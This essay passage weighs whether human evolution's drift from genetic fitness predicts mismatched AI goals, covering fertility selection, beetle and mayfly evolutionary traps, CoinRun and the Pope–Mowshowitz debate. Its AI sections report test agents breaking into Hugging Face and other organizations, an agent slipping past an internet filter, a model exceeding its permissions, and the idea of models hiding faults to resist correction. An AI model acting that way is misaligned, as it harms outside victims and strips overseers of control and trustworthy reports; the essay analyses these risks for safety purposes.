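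*R* = *h*² × *S*

The selection differential, *S*, is the trait's average among the parents minus its average in the whole population. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences. The response, *R*, is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. For example, if a farmer's sheep weigh 60 kg on average, the ones he breeds from average 68 kg, and the heritability is a quarter, their lambs should grow to about 62 kg.

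When the trait is the number of children, nobody has to pick the parents, because people with more children automatically count for more. Suppose 100 women have families of these sizes:

| Children per woman | Women | Children in these families |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| All | 100 | 200 |

The average woman has two children, but the average child comes from a family of three, because the 15 mothers of four or five account for 65 of the 200 children and the 20 childless women account for none. *S* is the difference between the two averages, which is one child. For family size, *S* always equals the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) divided by the mean, both 2 here. With a heritability of 0.15, the response is 0.15, so the next generation should average 2.15 children.

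At that rate, selection would need 20 generations, or more than 500 years, to raise fertility by three children per woman. The world's fertility rate fell by 2.6 children per woman between 1970 and 2024, or about two generations. Fertility fell almost nine times as fast as selection could restore it in this example.

A heritability of 0.15 is fairly low. Collins and Page report that modern estimates are usually between 0.2 and 0.4, and at 0.3 the recovery would take ten generations. The geneticist Ronald Fisher made one of the first estimates in 1930. He found that a woman had, on average, 0.21 more children for each additional child her mother had had. A mother supplies only half of her daughter's genes, so the heritability should be about twice that number, and Fisher put it at 0.4.

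Heritability can also change quickly. In a study of Danish twins born between 1870 and 1910, the heritability of women's family size rose from almost zero before the fall in births to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 during it. This makes sense if nearly everyone used to have as many children as health and marriage allowed, because an inherited preference for small families would have had little effect until people could choose how many children to have. The change that reduced births therefore also gave selection more variation to act on.

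The 20-generation estimate assumes that the variance, the heritability and everything else that affects births stay the same for five centuries, which is very unrealistic. It also assumes that children resemble their parents only because of genes. Milot, Mayer and colleagues (2011) point out in *Evidence for evolution in response to natural selection* that the equation has another weakness, because a trait can accompany reproductive success without causing it. This matters little for the number of children, which is nearly the same thing as reproductive success, but more for traits like schooling or the age at which people start a family.

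### Selection in living populations

Milot and colleagues avoided this weakness by estimating genetic change directly. They studied Île aux Coudres, an island in the St Lawrence River where 30 families settled in the eighteenth century and the church kept detailed registers. Couples there did not use birth control, and women who started earlier had more children who lived to 15. Between 1800 and 1939, the average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22.

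To separate genes from other influences, the researchers compared relatives of every degree in the island's family tree. They estimated that the genetic part of the age at first birth fell by almost three years. Chance alone would produce a trend that strong less than 1% of the time. When they excluded families with unusually long gaps between births, in case those families had spent time away from the island, the estimate was 1.7 years, and the corresponding probability was about 6%. Better food might also have brought births forward, but it should have improved children's survival as well, and survival was no better at the end of the period than at the beginning.

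So selection may have changed human behaviour noticeably in about five generations. But even strong selection doesn't always do this. *Divergent selection on, but no genetic conflict over, female and male timing* covers 350 years, or up to 12 generations, in a population where selection also strongly favoured earlier births. Men and women there still waited until their mid to late twenties, perhaps because they had to save enough to marry. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* describes a larger example from the later twentieth century, when women in Europe and the United States began having children much later, although selection strongly favours starting early.

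Researchers can also use genetic data to look for selection within one or two generations. They use polygenic scores, which add up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants on a trait. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated a score for schooling in 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men.

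The association was about as strong among women who all had the minimum schooling, so it did not arise simply because women with high scores stayed in school longer. The age at which women had children mattered more. When Kong and colleagues left out children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, women's scores no longer predicted how many children they had.

The average score in Iceland fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. At that rate, a fall of one standard deviation would take about 1,000 years. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on schooling, and Kong and colleagues think the average of a score that captured all of it could be falling two to three times as fast.

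Courtiol, Tropf and Mills (2016), in *When genes and environment disagree*, discuss Beauchamp's similar result for Americans born between 1931 and 1953. He estimated that selection was reducing schooling by about a month and a half per generation, while actual schooling was rising by far more. *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* (2024) found selection in the same direction across three generations of the survey he used.

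One possible reason is that genes that help people earn more make children easier to afford but also make time off work more expensive. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* sets out this theory, but only about half of the theory's predictions held in the three-generation study.

For most of human history there were no schools, so none of these variants can have spread then because of its effect on schooling. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* nevertheless found a long-term increase in the genetic predictor of schooling, the opposite of the recent trend in Iceland. Many of the same variants affect the risk of diabetes, so it is hard to tell which trait selection was acting on. But the reversal suggests that selection changed direction when conditions changed, as it did with the peppered moths.

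### Whether birth rates will recover

If people who want many children have them and pass on that desire, births should eventually rise again. There is some evidence that this has begun to matter. Among Danes born in 1968 and 1969, the 8.8% who had at least four siblings had 15.1% of the children born to the cohort by the end of 1994. The cohort was only in its mid-twenties then, so part of the difference may be that those from large families started having children earlier.

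Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled both the fall in births and a possible recovery. In their model, people inherit a preference for a large or a small family from their parents but pick up a way of life from the people around them. At the start, 80% would prefer a small family, but births stay high because there is no small-family way of life to copy. Once one appears, it spreads quickly among those who prefer small families. The people who still want large families then have more children in every generation, and if children reliably take after their parents, they eventually outnumber everyone else. Colleran explains that low fertility can last in the model only if people keep inventing new ways of life that favour small families.

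Collins and Page added heritability to the United Nations' forecasting method. The standard method assumes that once a country's fertility has fallen, it will fluctuate around a long-term average. They replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation, using a heritability of 0.3 and 30-year generations. They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. *S* is then exactly one child whatever the average family size, so births tend to rise by 0.3 per woman in each generation.

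| Projection for 2095–2100 | Standard method | With heritability |
|---|---|---|
| Births per woman, world | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Births per woman, Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| Births per woman, North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |

With heritability included, the world's population reaches 12.4 billion in 2100 and continues to grow. Without it, the figure is 11.3 billion.

The problem with this model is that only random variation can lower births once a country has completed its decline. In the 50 years since fertility in the European Union dropped below replacement, the model would have predicted a rise of about half a child per woman, but fertility fell further. Collins and Page acknowledge that cultural or environmental change could make births rise faster or slower than they project. *How Long Will Population Fall?* contrasts their forecast with papers that leave out heritability and warn that fertility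 may keep falling to far below replacement.

To last, a tradition of large families also needs enough of the children to stay in it. If the women in a religious community average 2.4 children and one child in five leaves, an average of 1.92 children per woman stay. The community then shrinks unless it attracts converts, even though its birth rate is above replacement.

High-fertility groups are also having fewer children than they used to. In the US National Survey of Family Growth, religious women have larger families than other women, but family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans in the survey who described themselves as religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. In 46 of 48 mostly developing countries with comparable surveys, women born more recently have had fewer children by age 30.

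Natural selection would probably undo a cultural change that happened once and then stopped, but it has not kept up with a culture that continues to change. Nobody knows whether the pressure towards small families will ease in time for selection to catch up.

Even if selection fully restored birth rates, it would not make people want to spread their genes. It would favour any heritable inclination that led to more births in a world with contraception, such as a stronger longing for babies or less patience with taking a pill every day. On Île aux Coudres, selection may have acted through the age at which girls matured. Selection would be replacing proxies that no longer work with ones that suit the new conditions. Its slowness therefore helps explain why people still have fewer children than would maximise their fitness, but not why they lack the desire to maximise it.

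### How quickly AI systems are changing

Speed matters most to Yudkowsky's version of the evolution argument, in which human behavior diverged from fitness late and suddenly. The equivalent danger for AI is that systems change faster than their developers can find and correct faults. Gradient descent is fast, but it corrects only what the training examples or the reward function reveal. Noticing a fault, finding its cause and devising a remedy is usually the slow part, so selection is most usefully compared here with the developers' work.

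METR, an organization that tests AI agents, tracks how quickly their abilities grow by estimating each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

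*Time Horizon 1.1* also reported that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time, including Anthropic's in *When AI builds itself* (2026), are closer to four months. Even at that slower rate, the horizon becomes eight times as long each year.

METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A longer horizon means that people can give a model longer and more varied work, some of which will be unlike anything the developers tested, but it doesn't imply that the model has new faults.

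### How quickly developers have responded

In an attack lasting from 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI later paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

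On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had announced a much wider pause covering other training of its most capable models and their use of tools. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to the chatbot incident, but the Associated Press linked it to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

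OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the July attack to trace it to its own agents. That is short compared with a doubling time of four months, and far shorter than the centuries selection would need to restore birth rates. But the attack had a victim who noticed it, and other faults can take longer to discover. At the end of July, according to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about two thirds in three months.

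A pause only gives developers time to find a remedy. The September incident came after the summer's pause, so whatever OpenAI had fixed by then was not enough. Developers can also make the same kind of repair as selection, changing the behaviour they have noticed but not the goal behind it, as ordinary safety training seems to have done in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment.

### Whether developers can stay ahead

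Developers have two advantages over natural selection. First, they can look for a problem before it does any harm. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of what it found in tests. Selection can act against a tendency only after some of the people who have it have left fewer descendants. Second, developers can stop to fix a problem before going further, whereas nothing could have held back contraceptives and universities until human tastes had adapted to them.

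The value of the second advantage depends on whether companies will use it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that in February 2026 the company dropped that pledge and said it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company that pauses alone may lose ground because it can't stop its competitors from training.

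AI may also shorten the time available. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, though the company used its own models for this assessment. If AI systems take over more of this work, the doubling time could shrink while people still need as long to read reports, argue about causes and agree on what to do. Pope expects this to produce only a modest jump, but critics reply that many copies of a capable researcher, all working at a computer's speed, could produce a very large one.

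The same systems could also search for faults and test fixes, so correction might speed up too. How much this would help depends on how easily people can check the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original researchers rejected both sets of results. Safety is probably harder to check than ability. A model that solves harder problems will usually get higher scores, but a model whose fault has been fixed may get the same scores as one that has learned when to hide it.

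A capable system might also resist correction. Few people would accept a treatment that made them care about fitness above everything else, but selection can act on them without their consent, because it depends only on who leaves descendants. Developers don't need a model's consent to retrain it either, but they do have to know about the fault, which the model may try to hide, and keep control of the system. In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI could still contain its agents and stop its training runs once it knew about the problem. METR's time horizons can't show how long that will last, because they measure how well a model does assigned tasks, not how well it could avoid correction.

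## Which drivers the argument depends on

If a gap between behaviour and fitness appears where one of the five drivers is missing, that driver can't be necessary for the gap. Foragers had no contraceptives, beetles have no culture, and neural networks have no genome. Comparing them with modern humans is a quick way to find out how much of the evolution argument would hold without each driver, although it can mislead when two causes only work together.

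### Foragers without modern surroundings

Foragers are the closest example we have of humans living without modern conditions. They did not aim to maximize inclusive fitness at all, but studies of the !Kung, Ache and Hadza left it uncertain how far their behaviour fell short of maximizing it. Modern conditions are therefore not needed for humans to lack fitness as a goal, but they may be needed for human behaviour to fall far short of maximizing it.

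So an AI's good behaviour in familiar conditions is weak evidence that it has the right goal. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* argues that anyone who judged ancestral humans by their behaviour would have thought them good at maximizing fitness. The optimist replies that aliens who asked how these humans would behave with advanced technology could have predicted that they would pursue sex, sugar and fun rather than gene frequencies. She is probably right about the broad outline, since a !Kung mother asked why she spaced her births would have mentioned her back, not her descendants. The pessimist answers that sensible aliens could also predict what language models will come to care about, and that it wouldn't be honesty or helpfulness. Neither offers a method for making such predictions.

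### Beetles on bottles and mayflies on bridges

Male Australian jewel beetles fly a metre or two above the ground looking for females, which are large, golden brown and flightless. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes males in Western Australia trying to mate with beer bottles, which were also golden brown and had small bumps that reflected light much as the dimples on a female do. The two biologists put four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour (KUNC, *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name*, 2013). Six males mounted the bottles, and each stayed until the biologists removed him. One stayed even while ants were biting him. According to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*, bottles of other shades did not interest the males.

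Biologists call this an evolutionary trap, in which a cue that once led animals to something good now leads them to something useless or harmful. *Evolution of the polycrisis* notes that researchers more often call it a mismatch when it happens to people. National Geographic (2013) describes a prediction that traps work better the more they resemble a cue that animals could once rely on. The right-hand wall in CoinRun fits this prediction, because it had always shown where the coin was.

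Jewel beetles have no teachers or traditions, and the male's response to a brown, dimpled surface is apparently innate. So a behavioural gap doesn't require culture, since an inherited proxy and a new kind of object are enough. The idea of a motivational gap is harder to apply to beetles. A beetle doesn't want descendants, but it has no concept of them and probably doesn't want anything in the sense that people do.

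The beetles are also poor evidence about capable AI, because they respond to a cue without planning and did not make the bottles they court. A more intelligent beetle might have recognized that the bottle was not a mate. In humans, intelligence helped create the gap between what people pursue and what increases their inclusive fitness, because people used it to invent things like condoms and sweeteners.

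KUNC reports that brewers eventually made their bottles smooth and the male beetles lost interest. But in 2015, rangers putting up road signs in Kalbarri National Park saw dozens of males trying to mate with fluorescent orange equipment. Removing one lure had evidently not changed what attracted the beetles. Similarly, AI developers can remove one opportunity to cheat from a training task without removing the tendency to cheat.

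In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, two biologists explain the error by saying that sperm takes little energy to make, so males lose little from an occasional mistake. Some of these mistakes were fatal, because ants dragged males off the bottles and left pieces of them on the ground.

Female mayflies on the Danube lose even more. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (Szaz, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) reports observations of them at a bridge in northern Hungary. The adults emerge from the river on August evenings and are dead by morning. After mating, the females fly upstream and each lay thousands of eggs on the water, which they recognize by the horizontally polarized light it reflects (light whose waves vibrate from side to side). Smooth asphalt reflects the same kind of light, and on warm nights masses of females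 laid their eggs on the road across the bridge. Dragonflies make similar errors in daylight, and *Polarized vision in the eyes of the most effective predators* mentions pairs laying eggs on the bonnet of a parked car.

A mayfly that lays its eggs on a road cannot learn from the result and has no surviving parent to copy. So a gap between behaviour and fitness can also arise without learning from reward within a lifetime.

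The ability to learn does not always help either. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) gives the example of a frog that lays her eggs in a pond and leaves. If the pond now dries out too early and her tadpoles die, she never finds out. Learning can even create a trap. Gannets learn that fishing boats provide easy food, then follow them for discarded fish that are unsuitable for their chicks. The meal rewards the parent immediately, so the parent has little reason to stop.

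Where a preference comes from also affects how long a trap lasts. *Trapped by habitat choice* argues that a trap based on a genetically fixed preference can be very stable. If animals learn to prefer the habitat they grew up in, a few will end up in the better habitat by accident, and their young will prefer it and multiply. By this reasoning, innate human tastes should be harder to correct than learned ones.

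### Networks without a genome

The CoinRun agent had no genome but still developed a version of both human gaps, so neither gap requires a genome bottleneck. The agent's goal differed from the rewarded one throughout training, and the difference appeared in its behaviour when the coin moved.

The genomic bottleneck could still affect how large the mismatch is. Varying the coin's position slightly during training was enough to redirect many CoinRun agents toward the coin. But if no genome of reasonable size could specify a desire for inclusive fitness, no amount of variety in ancestral life would have produced humans who wanted it. Comparing humans with networks can show that a mismatch doesn't require a genome, but not that mismatches would be as severe without one.

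The beetles are similarly limited as evidence about people. They show that animals without culture can waste their efforts on a false cue, but culture may still be a major cause of small families in Brazil.

### Causes that only work together

The mayflies also show how removing one cause at a time can give the wrong answer. The Hungarian bridge had lamps as well as an asphalt road. Szaz and colleagues compare it with an unlit bridge where another team had studied a different species of mayfly. Both bridges interrupted the trail of polarized light that guides females upstream. The females at the unlit bridge stopped, swarmed over the water and laid their eggs in the river, while those at the lit bridge flew up to the lamps and then came down on the asphalt.

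The researchers think a concrete road, which polarizes light poorly, would also remove much of the false signal, though the lamps would still distract and tire the insects. The asphalt matters, even though the unlit bridge alone might suggest it is harmless, because the lamps bring females within reach of it. Its presence also makes the lamps especially harmful. *Phototaxis and polarotaxis hand in hand* (Boda, Horváth and colleagues, 2014) likewise reports that bright light and polarized reflections reinforce each other in misleading water insects that fly at night.

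Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 females reach each of four bridges.

| Bridge | Females that lay on the road |
|---|---|
| Concrete, unlit | 0 |
| Asphalt, unlit | 10 |
| Concrete, lit | 10 |
| Asphalt, lit | 800 |

Replacing the asphalt on the last bridge would save 790 of the 800, and so would turning off the lamps, so the asphalt and the lamps each seem to cause 99% of the loss. But adding either one to the unlit concrete bridge causes only 10 losses, just over 1% of the 800. There is no correct way to divide the loss between them, because nearly all of it depends on having both.

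In humans, too, the failure depends on both the proxy and the changed environment. A forager with a taste for sweetness can be well fed, and diet cola wouldn't mislead an animal that chooses food by its energy, but the taste and the cola still matter because they cause the failure together. AI developers could likewise prevent a failure by removing either the wrong goal or the change in conditions, but an agent's good performance under unchanged conditions doesn't show that they have removed the wrong goal.

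### Possible, likely, or nearly total

People who cite evolution draw conclusions of very different strengths. The weakest is that a system can end up with a goal other than the one its training rewarded. One clear case is enough to establish this, and CoinRun would provide one without any evidence from human history, so this conclusion doesn't depend on any of the five drivers. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts it, although the post says that evolution supports little more.

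The stronger conclusion that a mismatch is likely requires some reason to think that whatever favoured proxies in humans will also favour them in AI. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* says the outcome depends on what developers train for and how they do it. Farmers have bred loyal dogs and meaty livestock, more or less as they intended. But when breeders chose the chickens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive birds that made their neighbours lay less. Selecting insects for small populations produced insects that ate one another's larvae. Both results met the selection criterion in a way the breeders had not intended. By contrast, researchers who examined a network trained on a kind of remainder arithmetic found that it had learned a genuine method of addition.

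The optimist thinks human motives differ so much from fitness partly because selection gave so little guidance. It favoured whatever spread, without showing organisms how to do so, while developers can give a model billions of examples of the output they want. The pessimist objects that developers then train the model by reinforcement learning, which gives less guidance. The optimist replies that they often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which makes strange ways of earning reward less likely.

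The case for "likely" therefore depends mainly on the genome bottleneck and on learning from reward. Only learning from reward has a clear counterpart in AI training, but a language model that already understands its developers' intentions needs proxies less than the limited learners Singh and colleagues studied. So the human example gives some support for "likely", but how much depends on the model and the training method.

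The strongest conclusion, held by the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, is that the mismatch will be nearly total and will grow with capability. He says parental love has become less closely connected to fitness as people have found more ways to help their families without leaving more descendants. He expects that people would give up DNA without regret if they could copy their minds into computers.

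The gap between what a system was selected for and what it does grows with capability only if the system's own abilities, rather than an outside cause such as factory soot, produce something like a changed environment. Correction must also be too slow to keep up with the change. Cultural evolution contributed to the human case by spreading new ways of life within a generation, but an AI might invent new options without culture. In humans, the gap did not grow as steadily as this argument suggests, because farming increased both human ability and the number of children.

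Whether a mismatch counts as nearly total also depends on how much value would be lost in a near miss, which the five drivers don't determine. The pessimist imagines that a good future requires getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right, which a random guess would do about once in 10³⁰ attempts. The optimist suspects that less precision is needed. She says we might not mind much if a reconstruction of Shakespeare's lost plays were only approximate. Human motives missed inclusive fitness completely but still produced eight billion people, so the human case doesn't settle the question either.

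| Driver | Gap it explains in humans | Counterpart in AI | Conclusion it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed environment | Much of the behavioural gap | Distribution shift, including changes an AI makes itself | That the mismatch grows |
| Genome bottleneck | Part of the motivational gap | None in gradient descent; reward code and written rules are a partial match | That a mismatch is likely or nearly total |
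| Learning from reward | Much of the motivational gap, and harmful learned wants such as addiction | Reinforcement learning | That a mismatch is likely or nearly total |
| Cultural evolution | Part of the recent fall in births | Training text, copying between models, shared notes | That the mismatch grows |
| Slow selection | Why the behavioural gap persists | Time that developers need to find and correct faults | That the mismatch grows |

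### Cars with landmines for hubcaps

Pope would go further than removing drivers one at a time. In his 2023 essay, which won a first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, he argues that if we understand the mechanism behind the sudden rise in human abilities, and AI development lacks it, we should not use evolution to forecast AI progress, even as an illustration. He reasons similarly about goals, blaming the near-total mismatch between human values and fitness on evolution's two-level process of selection and unsupervised learning.

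Pope compares the situation to engineers who want to build reliable cars. Someone warns them that cars may explode as they become more powerful, because an earlier company's cars sometimes did. The engineers investigate and find that the company was using landmines as hubcaps. In his view, they have learned almost nothing about their own cars. They might even take the wrong precautions, such as putting armour between the driver and the wheels, which would not stop a fuel tank from catching fire.

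The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied that this standard would rule out most reasoning from past cases, because we can nearly always find a mechanism that doesn't carry over exactly. He added that if the company had also been the leading manufacturer and made the best cars in the world, the hubcaps would be evidence of how badly a successful organization can overlook an obvious danger.

Mowshowitz also imagines a history in which humans became capable very gradually and consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. He says it would be strange if that history didn't make us more hopeful about AI. But if it would, then what actually happened should make us at least slightly less hopeful.

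This is correct, but the two pieces of news need not be equally large. Let the hypothesis be that training tends to produce mismatched goals even without a two-level process, and suppose we start by giving it a 50% chance. If it is true, we are 99% sure that humans will turn out not to want fitness. If it is false, we are still 95% sure, because Pope's mechanism would be enough to cause the mismatch. When we learn that humans don't want fitness, the probability of the hypothesis becomes

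0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

If humans had wanted fitness, the probability would have become 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05), or about 17%. With these numbers, Mowshowitz is right that the human case is evidence, and Pope is nearly right that we can ignore it. The human case is weaker evidence the more confident we are that evolution's peculiarities would have produced the mismatch anyway.

It is less clear how confident we should be. A commenter under Pope's essay points out that human abilities rose sharply at least twice, first when modern human behaviour appeared and again after the invention of farming. Culture accumulating over generations might explain the first rise, but people had already been passing on knowledge for a very long time when farming began. Kulveit's doubts about the role of culture also make it hard to claim that anyone fully understands this part of history.

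Mowshowitz also disputes Pope's conditions for repeating evolution's failure. He argues that an inner learner built by accident would behave the same as one built deliberately, that it might not need billions of times as much optimization as the outer process, and that supervising the inner learner may not work. He also notes that selection has always acted on cultures to some extent. For example, monastic orders stayed small because their members had no children, but this did not keep the wider culture aligned with fitness.

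Pope's claim that each person is a fresh training run does not reassure him either. If the claim is true, what people want depends heavily on the details of the data and conditions they learn from, and AI developers change those details with every new model.

Pope's conditional is most convincing when we apply it to one driver at a time, because the evolution analogy is too broad to accept or reject as a whole. If the genome bottleneck caused part of the human mismatch, that part should not make us more worried about AI, because gradient descent has no such bottleneck. We can't dismiss learning from reward in the same way, because developers also use it to train AI.

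### Whether evidence about AI replaces the comparison

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that we now have better evidence about AI than a comparison with evolution. In 2005, that comparison might have been among the best evidence available, but researchers have since trained many AI systems and can study directly how they behave in new situations. The post draws an analogy with forecasting war casualties. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, so it is reasonable to expect the same of the next war. But it would be absurd to estimate the casualties of the war in Ukraine that way, because even poor evidence about that war is better than an average over all wars.

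Direct evidence from training experiments can quickly outweigh the human case. One common rule for estimating a probability from a small number of cases adds one to the number of mismatches, adds two to the number of cases, and divides the first total by the second. With humans as the only case, the estimate is 2/3, or 67%. If researchers ran 100 relevant training experiments and found the wrong goal in 20, the estimate from the experiments alone would be 21/102, or 20.6%. Adding humans as one more case, with equal weight, would raise it only to 22/103, or 21.4%.

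The main difficulty with the rule is that it assumes all the cases are of the same kind. Yudkowsky's forecast concerns AI systems much more capable than the ones researchers have experimented on. Such systems are more like the next war than the one in Ukraine, and the post accepts that past cases help predict the next war. Recent wars are a better guide to it than ancient ones, and experiments on current networks are likewise a better guide to future AI than human evolution is. But these experiments justify less confidence than they would if capability made no difference.

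Pope suggests roughly the right kind of experiment. He lists eight methods for making models behave as intended and eleven recent advances in making them more capable, and proposes picking one of each at random to see whether the advance makes the method less effective. He expects few serious problems, except with methods that depend on a network's internal structure. Mowshowitz answers that all of these methods and advances belong to models of similar ability. He worries about what happens at much higher levels of ability, which these tests could not reach.

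The post also gives an example of how a comparison with animals can mislead. In 2015, its author expected that any AI capable of intelligent behaviour would have easily observed goals, because intelligent animals do. Language models later held good conversations without much sign of goals. That observation is becoming dated, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, six months after the post appeared, were certainly pursuing a goal.

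One commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* thinks the post attacks the wrong argument, because evolution was never part of the underlying one. That argument is that when training adjusts a very large number of weights until the loss is low, we still don't know how the network achieves the low loss, so we can't say with much confidence what it will do in situations unlike its training. Human evolution is one piece of evidence for this, perhaps the best known, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Another commenter answers the post's complaint that evolution has no goals by pointing out that gradient descent has none either.

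Simple algebra is enough to illustrate the underlying argument. Suppose a model has to learn the rule "return the input unchanged" from the examples 0, 1 and 2. The formula *x* fits perfectly, but so does

*x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)

because the extra term is zero for all three inputs. For an input of 3, the first formula gives 3 and the second gives 9. We could multiply the extra term by any number and the training error would still be zero, so there are infinitely many formulas that agree on the examples and disagree elsewhere. Adding more examples rules out some of them but always leaves infinitely many others.

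This shows that a mismatch can arise without genes or ancestors, but not that one is likely, since almost anyone would guess *x*, and neural networks also tend to learn simple functions. That tendency didn't prevent a mismatch in CoinRun, where "run to the right" may well have been simpler for the network to learn than "fetch the coin". To predict which rule a network will learn, researchers need to know what is simple for that network, which they can find out only by studying networks.
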